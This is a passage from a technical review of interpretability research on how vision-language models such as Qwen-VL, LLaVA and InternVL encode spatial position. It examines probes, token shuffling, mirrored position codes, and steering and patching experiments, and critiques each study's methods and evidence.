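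Qi and colleagues attribute the small drops to vector length. LLaVA's image tokens are much longer vectors than its text tokens, which they argue overwhelms the language model's position information. A version they trained with shortened image token vectors scored 59.3% on their synthetic questions, up from 56.6%. That fits their explanation, but the higher accuracy doesn't directly show that the model had started to use token order.

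Individual answers can also change while average accuracy barely moves. In *TIVS* (2026), three random reorderings of TinyLLaVA's image tokens changed accuracy on 192 POPE questions by an average of −0.17 points, with a 95% interval from −3.47 to 3.30. Yet 4.69% of the answers changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Replacing the tokens with random vectors that had similar statistics cut accuracy from 79% to between 51% and 54%, so accuracy did depend on the tokens' contents.

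### Rearranging position codes

A random shuffle can show that a model needs the shuffled information, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model should give. Cui and colleagues instead left every pixel in place and mirrored only the column numbers that the vision encoder attaches to the patches. In a grid with W columns, the patch in column w gets the number W − 1 − w. If the model takes left and right from these numbers, it should answer as though the picture were flipped left to right.

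Mirroring the code usually changed a model's answers to match those it gave for the flipped picture. On 383 left/right questions from CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers with the mirrored code agreed with its answers to the flipped picture in 93.2% of cases. Its answers to the original and flipped pictures agreed in only 8.6%. The corresponding figures were 89.6% and 6.3% for Qwen3-VL-4B, and 84.3% and 19.8% for InternVL3-2B.

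Cui and colleagues also mirrored the position numbers that the language model assigns to the image tokens. In a separate test, they mirrored the order of the tokens but left each token's number unchanged. The table gives the share of left/right answers that changed. All but one of its figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped picture.

| Rearrangement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
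|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's column numbers, mirrored | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Encoder's column numbers, random, the two objects swap order | 62.2% | 44.6% | 69.6% |
| Encoder's column numbers, random, the two objects keep their order | 31.2% | 16.6% | 43.5% |
| Language model's column numbers, mirrored | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Order of tokens, mirrored | 2.9% (all questions) | 0.3% | 2.0% |

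The encoder's code clearly influences these answers far more than the language model's numbering does. The 0.3% for Qwen2.5-VL is weak evidence, though, because that model uses column numbers to rotate vectors by tiny angles. In a picture 36 tokens wide, mirroring the numbers changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B the average change is 0.32 radians, and the answers still hardly changed. The language model's numbering and token order may also provide a weak backup. When Cui and colleagues removed column information from the encoder, left/right accuracy fell to about 50%. Among the 40-odd questions per model that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still got right in both versions, mirroring the numbers and token order together changed about 30% of the answers.

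The random rearrangements in the table show how much of the effect comes from disruption. They cover only questions where the researchers could locate both objects. Answers changed much more often when the two objects swapped order, as expected if the model reads left and right from the code. But answers also changed fairly often when the order stayed the same. If the model can't interpret a scrambled picture, its answer is a guess, and with two options a guess differs from the original answer half the time.

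What'sUp is a set of photographs of objects in controlled arrangements. It has four answer options (left, right, on and under), so a reversed answer can be told apart from a guess. Mirroring the encoder's columns changed at least 99% of the left/right answers and reversed 72% to 95% of all left/right answers. In the Qwen models, only 3% to 39% of the answers changed by random rearrangement became the opposite direction, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the other three options. So random shuffling mostly scrambled these models' answers, while mirroring usually reversed them.

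The result of one control is harder to explain. Shifting every column number by half the picture's width, with wraparound, keeps the left-right order of two objects in the same half and reverses the order of two objects in opposite halves. This shift changed about 80% of the answers in CV-Bench. In InternVL3-2B, it changed a larger share of answers when the order stayed the same (96.8%) than when it was reversed (82.6%). That model may judge left and right partly by which half of the picture an object is in, but Cui and colleagues couldn't separate this from judging by the objects' order.

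The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 32 layers. In 28 of them, a patch can attend only to patches in the same small window, and in the other four, attention is unrestricted. Mirroring the column numbers in the 28 windowed layers changed 6.7% of the answers, while mirroring them in the other four changed 95.4%. Mirroring them in the last layer alone changed 72.5%. Every layer applies the column numbers afresh, so these results show where the numbers affect the answer, which isn't necessarily where the encoder first represents position.

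The same method can help test whether a model treats objects higher in the picture as farther away. If it does, mirroring the encoder's row numbers should disturb its depth answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the row numbers changed 43.9% of depth answers, while mirroring the column numbers changed 19.7%. Mirroring the row numbers changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the height cue and 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Randomly rearranging the row numbers changed fewer answers, but the changes were almost as consistently in the same direction. The results therefore support the idea that the model's depth answers depend on the row numbers, but they don't show that the model uses the mirrored numbers as heights.

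Mirroring the codes also has side effects. Mirroring the columns lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 16 to 18 points, while flipping the picture left it unchanged. Mirroring the codes isn't fully equivalent to flipping the picture, because each patch keeps its original pixels.

The Dirichlet ratio would probably not detect the effect at all, because a layout and its mirror image have the same ratio. In the three-object example, the states 3, 2 and 0 are a mirror image of 0, 1 and 3, and their energy is also 1.248. A layer could therefore have the same low ratio and small p-value before and after an edit that reverses nearly every answer about left and right.

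## Which layers carry position in published measurements

Studies of fairly similar models put the best layer for reading position anywhere from a fifth to more than three quarters of the way through the decoder. Some of this spread comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from what researchers try to read and which tokens they read it from. Both choices already affect the results in the vision encoder.

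### In the vision encoder

Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that classifiers given a single image token's vector can predict the token's row and column in the encoder's early layers but not in the last ones. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. They showed Llama-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 scatter plots with up to 16 markers at whole-number coordinates, each marker with its own combination of colour and shape. For each combination, such as the red square, a linear probe predicted the marker's coordinates. When tested on coordinate pairs that hadn't occurred in training, the probes were right every time at every encoder layer that feeds the language model, including the last.

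Both results can be true because the probes had different inputs. Tartaglini and colleagues joined the vectors of all image patches, in a fixed order, into one long vector. For Llama-3.2, this vector has 1,601 patches with 1,280 numbers each, or about two million numbers. If the features of a red square are in the section for patch 700, the probe can locate the square even if nothing in that patch's own vector indicates its location. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' classifier receives one vector without its place in the order, so it succeeds only if the vector itself encodes the location.

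The perfect score therefore shows that an object's features stay tied to its part of the picture. This is a fairly weak finding because the images are coloured markers on a white background, and a linear probe on the raw pixels might do nearly as well.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, compared layers by task scores instead of probes. They trained 24 versions of a small LLaVA-style model, each using the output of a different layer of its 24-layer CLIP encoder. On CV-Bench, the second-to-last layer, which LLaVA normally uses, gave 44.3% accuracy, while layers 18 and 20 both gave 47.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that middle layers are better for tasks such as counting and finding objects.

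This is consistent with position information fading towards the end of the encoder, but the evidence is weak. The last layer scored 46.7%, so the gap between the last two layers is almost as large as the middle layers' advantage. On the three-dimensional half of CV-Bench, where guessing between two options would score about 50%, the best layer scored 55.1% and the second-to-last 50.5%.

### Image tokens in the decoder

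An image token's row and column become readable again inside the language model. In the main text, Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that readability peaks at about layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. They swap the two LLaVA values in the supplement, so one version must be a mistake, though a difference of one layer hardly matters here.

One paper found that after the projector, only tokens in the picture's four corners still carry a strong sign of their location. It suggests that the language model uses the corners to work out where each row of tokens ends. A simpler explanation may be that the model learns each token's location from its place in the sequence. LLaVA-1.5 turns every picture into 24 rows of 24 tokens, so token 310 is always in row 12, column 22 (counting from 0). The language model processes the tokens in order and could learn this pattern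 during training without using the corners.

Under either explanation, the rising curve shows that tokens come to encode their own positions in the image grid, which are the same for every picture. A token's position gives information about the scene only when combined with what the token depicts.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the addresses come from token order. They asked the models to draw a box around an object, with and without shuffling the image tokens that entered the language model. Shuffling cut the box score from 35.3% to 1.9% in LLaVA-7B, from 47.0% to 0.3% in LLaVA-13B and from 72.6% to 4.7% in InternVL3.5-8B. The models still named the objects about as well as before. When Qi and colleagues did a similar shuffle in LLaVA-1.5-7B, it barely affected performance on general questions about photographs, presumably because few of those questions need an address.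 Left/right answers may depend on something other than token order, since Cui and colleagues could reverse them in three other models by mirroring the encoder's column numbers.

*From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) tested the complementary property, whether a token's vector encodes what the token shows. A linear probe assigns each image token to one of 150 categories, such as "floor" or "ceiling". Arranged in the original grid, the predictions form a segmentation, which is a map of the picture by category. Each category's score is its intersection over union, the area where the prediction and the truth agree divided by the area that either of them covers. The overall score is the mean across categories. If "floor" truly covers 100 patches, and the probe predicts 100 patches of which 50 are right, the score for "floor" is 50/150, or 33%.

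They trained three models with the same language model, Vicuna-7B, and different encoders:

| Encoder | Encoder output | After the projector | Best decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 |
| DINOv2 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| SigLIP | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 |

The score drops at the projector and then recovers, most sharply in the first decoder layers. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL. The size of the drop varies a lot and is only 1.2 points for CLIP. In Zou and Marttinen's depth-order test on Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy instead rose sharply across the projector.

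The CLIP result is odd because the decoder's tokens gave a better segmentation than CLIP's own output, even though all the decoder's information about the picture came from CLIP.

### How readability can rise without new information

Suppose s is the scene, x the picture, h₀ all the hidden states that enter the decoder, and hₖ all the hidden states after layer k. The mutual information I(s; h) measures how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about s. If the picture is the only source of information about the scene, the data-processing inequality gives

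I(s; hₖ) ≤ I(s; h₀) ≤ I(s; x).

The decoder computes hₖ from h₀ with fixed weights, so any guess about the scene that can be made from hₖ can also be made from h₀ by running the same layers first. General knowledge in the weights, such as that rooms have ceilings, doesn't change this. If two different scenes produce exactly the same h₀, they also produce the same hₖ at every later layer and can't be distinguished there.

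The inequality applies to all tokens together and to readouts of any complexity, but a published curve usually covers only some of the tokens and only linear readouts. The curve can therefore rise when information moves into the tokens that the probe reads or becomes easier to read linearly.

A formal definition of readability in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows why the form matters. A quantity z is readable from a vector a, within an error ε, if

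inf E[d(γ(a), z)] ≤ ε,

where d is the distance between the predicted and true values, and the infimum is the lowest average error that any readout γ in a chosen class can approach. For a linear probe, the class contains only functions of the form Wa + b. Nothing stops this lowest error from falling between one layer and the next, because a layer can carry out a step that a linear readout can't.

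In the earlier level-camera example, the best linear fit from picture height v to depth had an R² of 0.88. A layer that computes 1/v and adds it to the hidden state would raise the R² to 1.00, even though v already determined the depth.

Movement of information between tokens is easiest to see at the name tokens, where Dan could read no depth at layer 0 but most of it by layer 20. This movement probably also explains much of the CLIP result. A patch of plain white ceiling looks much like a patch of overcast sky, but neighbouring patches that show walls can identify it as ceiling. Wu and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between image tokens in pictures where the probe had mistaken one category for another. Blocking attention to the tokens wrongly labelled "sky" made the errors disappear in earlier layers, while blocking attention to the tokens correctly labelled "ceiling" left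 more errors.

That is good evidence that neighbours affect a token's apparent category. However, the experiment compared both conditions with the unmodified model, and apparently not with blocking an equal number of random tokens. It also blocked attention in every layer at once, so it can't show which layers produce the effect.

A linear probe's score can fall between layers because information has disappeared or because it has taken a form that the probe reads less well. If the score recovers in a later layer, the information was still present. CLIP's category information, for example, must have survived the projector, because a decoder layer recovers it. With DINOv2 and SigLIP, even the best decoder layer scores below the encoder, so some information may have been lost, or it may remain in a form that the probe can't read.

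The argument also depends on the picture being the only source, and decoders often have others:

- **Token order.** It supplies the row and column of every image token, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues' curve could rise even if the encoder's output contained no trace of location.
- **The question.** Wording such as "the lamp above the rug" describes part of the layout.
- **Image features that arrive later.** Qwen3-VL's DeepStack additions reach the first three decoder layers. Llama-3.2 combines six encoder layers and makes them available at every fourth decoder layer. A rise at one of these layers may reflect a new delivery from the encoder.

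### Text tokens

The model produces its answer from a text token, so position information has to reach the text at some point. Tartaglini and colleagues also trained probes on the language model's layers, and these were less accurate than the probes on the encoder, which were perfect. In Llama-3.2, accuracy rose gradually through the layers, with a jump after the first layer that receives image features, but never reached the encoder's level. In LLaVA-OneVision it fell sharply and stayed low, while in InternVL3 it remained fairly high throughout. They conclude that the models lose access to position as information passes from the encoder to the language model.

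The behaviour of two models supports part of this. Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most basic chart questions when the prompt listed the correct coordinates, so they evidently have trouble getting coordinates from the picture. InternVL3, whose probes held up best, also reported a marker's coordinates most accurately (91.5% correct, against 63.9% for Llama-3.2 and 41.9% for LLaVA-OneVision).

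The comparison of probes is much weaker evidence about where the problem starts. The encoder probes read every image patch, but the language-model probes read only the tokens of the written prompt. A low score for the language-model probes means that the prompt tokens don't encode the coordinates linearly. The image tokens might still encode them, at least in LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which place image tokens in the decoder's input. In LLaVA-OneVision, Wu and colleagues found that the image tokens' categories became more readable as the tokens passed through the decoder.

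*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes in more detail how position information reaches the text. It studies MolmoBot, a robot-control model that combines a VLM with a second network, the action expert, which produces the arm's movements. Each network has 36 layers. The VLM receives an instruction such as "Pick up the mug" and pictures from two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist. It gets no readings from the arm's joints, so it has to infer the gripper's position from the pictures.

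The researchers moved the arm and the target object independently in simulated houses, then fitted ridge regressions to predict each one's three-dimensional position. They held out whole houses for testing. Before scoring each layer, they subtracted each scene's average from the true and predicted positions, much as Dan did.

The gripper's position was readable from the first layer. The target's was not readable from the instruction tokens until layer 12, with scores at or below zero before that, and the scores peaked at layers 18 to 21. At the chosen layers, the R² within scenes was 0.92 for the gripper and 0.57 for the target. (Without subtracting the scene averages, the target's score was 0.75, partly because table heights differ between houses.)

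The study doesn't test why the target's position appears in later layers than the gripper's, but there is a plausible explanation. The gripper looks much the same in every scene, so even the first layer could learn to find it. The target could be any object on the table, so the model has to identify which one the instruction names before it can encode its position.

The action expert followed a similar sequence. It receives the joint readings directly, and its gripper probe was nearly perfect at every layer. It gets information about the target only through attention to the VLM, with each expert layer attending to the VLM layer at the same depth. The target's position became readable in the expert from layer 18.

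The same study reports that the image tokens carry little of the target's position at any layer. But the probe read an average over a group of tokens, and averaging across a whole picture discards each token's location and mixes the target's few tokens with hundreds of others. A separate probe on individual image tokens could detect whether an object that the instruction didn't mention was visible in that token's patch. The image tokens may well contain the layout as Tartaglini and colleagues' encoder patches do, as features in the right places.

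### When the question comes first

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the question before the image when prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, so that the image tokens could depend on the question. Each picture contained three coloured shapes, and one type of question asked, for example, which shape was above the green square. A linear probe used the image tokens covering each shape to predict whether that shape was the answer.

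Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. It stayed at chance when the text before the picture was empty, described all the shapes, or described shapes that weren't there. These controls show that the probe wasn't exploiting some regularity in the pictures, but accuracy couldn't have been much higher in them, because nothing identifies the correct shape without the question.

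The spatial questions give stronger evidence than the other two types, which asked, for example, how many shapes were red or whether there was a circle. In those, the model might simply mark any object that matches a word in the question. The spatial questions name only the green square, and the probe has to identify a different shape by its relation to the square. The image tokens therefore seem to carry the result of a spatial comparison, which in the usual order could appear only in the text tokens.

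Several layers later, the tokens of the relevant shape also encoded its colour and form more strongly. Colour can mask the layout in the graph-based measures, the Dirichlet ratio and RSA, and if the question comes before the picture, the strength of the colour signal depends on the question. Two researchers who ask different questions about the same pictures could therefore identify different layers as best.

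### Comparing the peaks

The table gives each published layer number as a share of the model's total decoder layers. Some studies count the first layer as 0 and others as 1, which can shift a share by about three percentage points.

| Study and model | Quantity | Tokens read | Measure | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues, InternVL3.5-8B | Token's own row and column | Each image token | Classifier accuracy | 7 of 36 | 19% |
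| Same, LLaVA-13B | Same | Same | Same | 13 of 40 (supplement: 12) | 33% |
| Same, LLaVA-7B | Same | Same | Same | 12 of 32 (supplement: 13) | 38% |
| Wu and colleagues, SigLIP with Vicuna-7B | Category | Each image token | Intersection over union | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Same, CLIP with Vicuna-7B | Same | Same | Same | Apparently 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Wang and Gao, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Scene coordinates | Object's image tokens | Ridge regression | 12 of 28 | 43% |
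| Same | Neighbourhoods | Same | Dirichlet ratio | About 17 of 28 | 61% |
| Dan, Qwen3-VL-4B | Depth | Object's image tokens | R² | 16 of 36 | 44% |
| Same | Same | Name token | R² | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Dan, Qwen3-VL-8B | Depth | Object's image tokens | R² | 28 of 36 | 78% |
| *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, MolmoBot | Target's position | Instruction tokens | R² | 18–21 of 36 | 50–58% |
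| Same | Gripper's position | Text before the instruction | R² | 20 of 36, readable from the first | 56% |
| Song, Lepori and Pavlick, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Whether the question asks for the object | Object's image tokens | Classifier accuracy | Middle to late | – |
| Tartaglini and colleagues, three models | Chart coordinates | Prompt tokens | Classifier accuracy | None reaches the encoder's score | – |

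The simplest quantity, a token's row and column, peaks earliest. The decoder can work it out from the token's place in the sequence, without using the picture or the question. Locating an object named in the instruction takes several steps, and its position peaks later. These measurements describe different abilities, so averaging their shares to find a typical "spatial layer" would be meaningless.

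Even within one model, the result can depend on which tokens are probed. Dan's name-token reading comes four layers later than the image-token one, as expected if position information has to pass from the image to the name. In MolmoBot, the wrist camera's image tokens showed from the first layer whether the gripper was touching the target. The fixed camera's image tokens and the text tokens became similarly informative only in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues' probes also read position better from image tokens inside the decoder than from name or answer tokens.

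The choice of measure also affects which layers appear to carry position, as the gap between Wang and Gao's two rows suggests. Even the range of distances can matter. In MolmoBot, one probe for the gripper's distance to the target covered distances below 15 centimetres and another covered 15 to 70 centimetres, and the two used almost perpendicular directions (a cosine of 0.04). Removing 32 directions that encode the longer distances reduced the far probe's R² from 0.84 to nearly zero, while the near probe still scored 0.71. A single probe for all distances would mostly follow the encoding of the longer ones, because they account for most of the variation. Its curve across layers could therefore miss a change in how the model encodes short distances.

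Changing a model's design can change which layer scores best, even when researchers measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues trained a second version of each model in which image tokens could attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones. With SigLIP, the best layer moved from layer 12 to the last layer, 32, and the best score rose from 35.4 to 41.3. With CLIP and DINOv2, the best score rose by less than half a point.

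The change helped the first tokens most. In the standard CLIP model, the top-left patch can't attend to any other part of the picture. The probe labelled that patch correctly 62% of the time in the standard model and 76% in the new version. This advantage shrank quickly over the following patches, so it doesn't explain why SigLIP improved so much. Some of that improvement could be chance variation between training runs.

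Models that receive image features at several depths are even harder to compare. In Llama-3.2, the encoder's output is available again every four layers, so a middle layer may have just received image features that a LLaVA model would have had from the start. The image features that Qwen3-VL adds could explain some of the early rise in Dan's 8B curve, but not any changes between layers 4 and 28.

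Several of the peaks are also only slightly higher than the scores at other layers. Dan's depth score for the 4B model rises only slightly between layer 0 and layer 16, and with readings at every fourth layer, the true maximum could easily be a few layers away. The result for MolmoBot is much clearer, because the target's position goes from unreadable to readable within the decoder. In that case, the layer where the rise begins is more informative than the exact location of the peak.

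## Interventions that test whether the answer depends on encoded position

To find out whether a model uses the position that a probe can read, researchers change the hidden states and check what else changes. Wang and Gao did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They took three objects in each of five scenes, added a vector to each object's image tokens at layer 12, and reran their coordinate probe. The vector was meant to shift the object along the scene's x-axis by 0.15 or 0.30 in either direction, in units normalised for each scene, which gave four conditions with 15 trials each. The probe's reading moved in the intended direction in 54 of the 60 trials (90%). With a control vector of the same length, it did so in 29 of 60, which is about chance.

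The paper presents this as its strongest causal evidence that the model uses the extracted layout. But the probe isn't part of the model, and the way the two vectors were built almost guarantees this result.

### Why the reading had to move

The probe is a matrix W with three rows, which turns a hidden state h into three coordinates, Wh. Wang and Gao used the pseudoinverse of W to find a vector v for which Wv = (1, 0, 0). Adding α times this vector to the hidden state gives

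W(h + αv) = Wh + (α, 0, 0).

The x-reading therefore changes by exactly α, and the other two readings stay the same. For the control, they chose a random vector u for which Wu = 0, so

W(h + αu) = Wh.

Suppose a probe for x has the weights (3, 4). The recipe gives v = (0.12, 0.16), and a control of the same length is u = (0.16, −0.12). For the hidden state (1, 1), the probe's output is 7. Adding 0.3v raises the output to 7.3, while adding 0.3u leaves it at 7. The same would happen with any weights, including the meaningless weights of a probe trained on coordinates shuffled at random among the objects.

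The measured shifts were only 30% to 47% of α, probably because one decoder layer could respond to the edit before the probe measured it. Wang and Gao added the vector to the input of layer 12, and the probe seems to read that layer's output. The experiment therefore tests whether the change persists through one layer, which it should, since each layer only adds to what it receives.

The appendix does not report the model's answers after the intervention, so it does not show whether the model would place the object further along the x-axis. The probe was also apparently trained on ordinary hidden states, before the projection that removes colour and shape, so the test provides little evidence about the subspace that remains after that projection.

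Wang and Gao measured answer accuracy in a different experiment, in which they trained the middle layers for 500 steps with a penalty on Dirichlet energy. Qwen's accuracy on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, was 35.6% with the penalty and 29.3% after the same training without it. This suggests that a tidier layout helps, but training changes the model, so the experiment can't show what the original model relied on. They also report the best of several penalty strengths, apparently chosen on the benchmark itself. The best strength for Qwen raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

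### Steering, patching and knockout

Steering adds a chosen vector to hidden states, as Wang and Gao did. Activation patching replaces hidden states with ones copied from a run on a different input. The model really produces these copied states, though it may never produce them in that combination. Token ablation replaces a token's state with zeros or an average.

Attention knockout leaves the states alone and cuts a connection between tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

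aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where s is a score that the layer computes for each pair. Setting sᵢⱼ to minus infinity makes the weight zero. The remaining weights still have to add up to 1, so they grow. If the name token of "red cube" gives 60% of its attention to the cube's image tokens, blocking those tokens multiplies its other weights by 2.5. The name token then loses the cube and also receives more of everything else, which is why researchers should compare the result with blocking equally important tokens elsewhere. Schaumlöffel and colleagues use knockout and token ablation to study how VLMs locate objects, and Wu and colleagues' test with the white ceiling was also a knockout.

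With any of these methods, a result is convincing when the intervention produces the specific new answer the researcher predicted, because simply damaging the model can also change its answer. Many studies measure the log-odds, ln(P(True)/P(False)), because it can reveal shifts too small to change the answer. For example, raising the log-odds by 1.5 flips the answer if the probability of "True" goes from 40% to 75%, but not if it goes from 10% to 33%.

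### Steering the object's name

Kang and colleagues steered the tokens that name objects using vectors called spatial IDs. They computed each ID by subtracting an object's average state from its state at one position. To shift a dog's encoded position to the left, they added the ID for a cell on the left and subtracted the ID for the mirror-image cell on the right. They counted an answer as swapped if the edit changed which of "left" and "right" was more probable. On photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, edits meant to reverse the answer swapped a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models. Random vectors of the same length as the IDs swapped 29.5%.

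Two other comparisons are more informative than the one with random vectors. In LLaVA, moving the ID sideways had no effect on answers about above and below, and moving it vertically had no effect on answers about left and right. A general disruption would probably have affected both kinds of answer. The effect also depends on which token receives the ID. In the 3B Qwen model, adding IDs to the object's name swapped 81% of answers, while adding them to the words "left" and "right" in the question swapped 48%. In LLaVA-13B the figures were 48% and 15%.

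However, the size of the edits is a problem. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the state they were editing. They say that subtracting the opposite ID brings the length back down, but IDs from opposite sides point in roughly opposite directions, so the subtraction should make the edit longer, up to ten times the length of the original state. That would leave very little of "dog". The later layers clearly respond to this direction when it dominates the token, but it is less clear how much they respond to the ordinary differences between a dog on the left and a dog on the right. The random vectors may also have been shorter than the full edit, and the reported figures come from the three layers where the IDs worked best.

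In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing only the height in the ID also changed answers about depth, though the direction of the effect is unclear. The IDs that favoured "above" reportedly also favoured "front", but objects higher in a picture are usually farther away, and the text elsewhere pairs "above" with "behind".

### Layout in the background of the picture

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* uses patching, with inputs chosen so that different explanations predict different answers. The simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row. Suppose they are red, green and blue, and the question asks for the colour to the left of the green square. The answer is red. A second picture has other colours, and the question asks for the colour of the square on the right, which is black. The researchers copied the last token's state from the second run into the first.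 If that state holds the answer itself, the model should now output "black". If it holds only the position, "third square", the model should output "blue", which is the wrong answer to both questions.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the state at layers 0 to 19 left the answer as red. At layers 20 to 22 the answer became blue, and from layer 23 it became black. The last token therefore seems to represent a place in the row first and then the colour at that place, so the place is an intermediate result that the model's answer depends on.

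The researchers then looked for the source of this order by patching image tokens. They took a second picture with the red and blue squares swapped, and copied the right-hand third of its tokens into the left-hand third of the first picture, and the left-hand third into the right. This kept red on the left and blue on the right, but each side's vectors now came from the opposite side of the second picture. When asked what was to the left of the green square, the model answered blue. The patch had this effect from layer 0 until about layer 23 of 28. Copying only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change the answer at any layer.

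They conclude that the encoder spreads information about the layout across tokens for the whole picture, including the background. Linear probes trained only on tokens that showed an object support this, because they also assigned background tokens to the position of the nearest object. These assignments formed strips across the picture.

The two patches differ greatly in size, however. The picture has 12 × 12 tokens, and each square covers four. If the strips run from top to bottom, they contain 96 of the 144 tokens, while the two squares contain eight. Changing twelve times as many tokens would have a larger effect under most explanations, so patching the background alone would be a fairer test of whether it matters more than the objects.

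The researchers tested what the decoder can do without the encoder's layout by replacing each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of that square alone in the middle, and the background tokens with tokens from an empty picture. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33% expected by chance. Patching only the squares' tokens at layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the decoder can apparently work out the order itself, presumably from the order of the tokens. The researchers regard the encoder's signal as dominant and the decoder's as a backup. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that mirroring the encoder's column numbers reversed answers, while mirroring the decoder's had almost no effect.

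The researchers also tried to strengthen the encoder's signal in 2,687 COCO photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. Accuracy rose from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% in Gemma-3-4B. With random directions, it reached 65% and 57%. For these figures, they chose how strongly to add the directions separately for each photograph, which could favour the correct answer, but they say the gains persist when the strength is chosen on other photographs.

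I'm less sure why the edit works. The formula as written makes the same addition to every token, so the edit doesn't directly increase the difference between left and right. A horizontal probe also corrected 33% of the mistakes on vertical questions, almost as many as a vertical probe (35%). The researchers take this as evidence of a shared code for order, but the edit might help for a reason unrelated to direction.

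### Swapping two objects' depths

Dan tested depth in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B with 240 statements about which of two objects is closer. He estimated an encoding direction for depth, which is the direction an object's hidden state moves as its depth increases (not the same as a probe's weights). He then added multiples of this direction to the two objects' image tokens to swap their encoded depths. For a cube at 3 metres and a sphere at 6, the edit adds 3 metres to the cube's encoded depth and subtracts 3 from the sphere's.

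Most of the clear effects come from edits four times this size. These larger edits would put the cube at 15 metres and the sphere 6 metres behind the camera, so no real picture would produce such states. At layers 8 and 12, they raised the log-odds of "True" by 1.2 to 1.7 for statements that the swap should make true, and lowered them by 2.0 to 2.4 for statements that it should make false. At layer 12, between 6.7% and 8.8% of answers changed to match the swap, compared with 2.1% to 2.9% for random edits. The answers therefore depend on something along this direction, but over 90% of them stayed the same.

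Random edits need care as a control because they pull the log-odds towards zero, which raises them wherever the model first answered "False". Dan therefore compared the edits separately for each first answer. In the 4B model at layer 12, the depth swap moved the log-odds in the intended direction by 2.26 when the first answer was "False" and by 1.39 when it was "True". Random edits moved them by 0.42 and 0.50, respectively.

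Edits to the name tokens show why a swap has to be tested both on statements it should make false and on statements it should make true. These edits lowered the log-odds of "True" by 4.2 to 5.6 for statements that should have become false, more than any depth swap in the image tokens did. But they also lowered the log-odds by 0.3 to 0.5 for statements that should have become true. The edits made the models less inclined to say "True" whatever the statement was, so the larger drop alone does not show that the models store depth in the name tokens.

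For "between", Dan moved the middle object to exactly halfway between its neighbours, using ground positions in one edit and picture positions in another. The picture edit raised the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.44 and the ground edit by 0.10 to 0.16, but the picture edits were also larger. The ground edits flipped no more answers than random edits did, so this test gives no evidence that the models use ground positions to judge "between".

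An edit can also change answers by pushing the model towards a word it already favours. Liao and colleagues found that one model's above/below answers barely changed when grey rectangles replaced the photographs. They also distinguish three kinds of depth representation, which Zou and Marttinen summarise as grounded, prior-driven and inverted. Dan places his depth swaps in the category where the information is readable and the model uses it with the right sign. Running the same edits on grey pictures would also be useful, since an edit that works equally well on them probably acts on the answer rather than on a position the model saw.

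### Why these edits can't separate depth from picture height

The depth swap worked much better than swapping the objects' picture positions, which had little more effect than a random edit. Depth and height in the picture are too closely related in Dan's scenes for him to conclude that the models use depth and not height.

Part of the problem is that an object's column, row, size and sideways position together explain 90% of the variation in its depth. Only the remaining 10% can be used to estimate a separate depth direction, so the standard error is about √10, or 3.2, times as large as it would be if depth were unrelated to those four variables.

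More data would help with that, but not with the shape of the relation. For the earlier camera, 1.5 metres above the floor, depth is 900/v, where v is the number of pixels below the horizon. Suppose a layer computes 1/v and the model compares objects only by that number. The number is just a transformed picture height, but it is exactly proportional to depth, so a regression on both depth and v would attribute all of it to depth. Swapping "depth" would then change the answers and swapping v would not, which is the pattern Dan found. His cameras vary, so the match wouldn't be perfect, but with a correlation of −0.94 this explanation is still quite possible.

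Swapping depth alone also creates an inconsistent object, with the depth of one thing and the picture position of another. Swapping both together avoids this. At layer 8, the combined swap moved the answers about as far as the depth swap did, but at layer 12 it moved them much less (rises of 0.32 to 0.44). The depth and position changes may partly cancel, or the larger edit may do more damage.

The remedy is to estimate the direction in scenes where height and depth vary independently.

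### Writing the depth order back

Zou and Marttinen did this by rendering scenes in which the nearer object was equally likely to be higher or lower in the picture, and larger or smaller. They trained a classifier on the difference between the two objects' averaged image tokens and took its direction v. For a new pair with average states c_A and c_B, they calculated

z = v·(c_A − c_B).

A positive z means the probe decodes object A as nearer. They then added a multiple of v to A's tokens and subtracted it from B's, or the reverse if z was negative. This edit strengthens the order the probe already decodes, without using the true order. They chose the layer and the edit strength using separate scenes.

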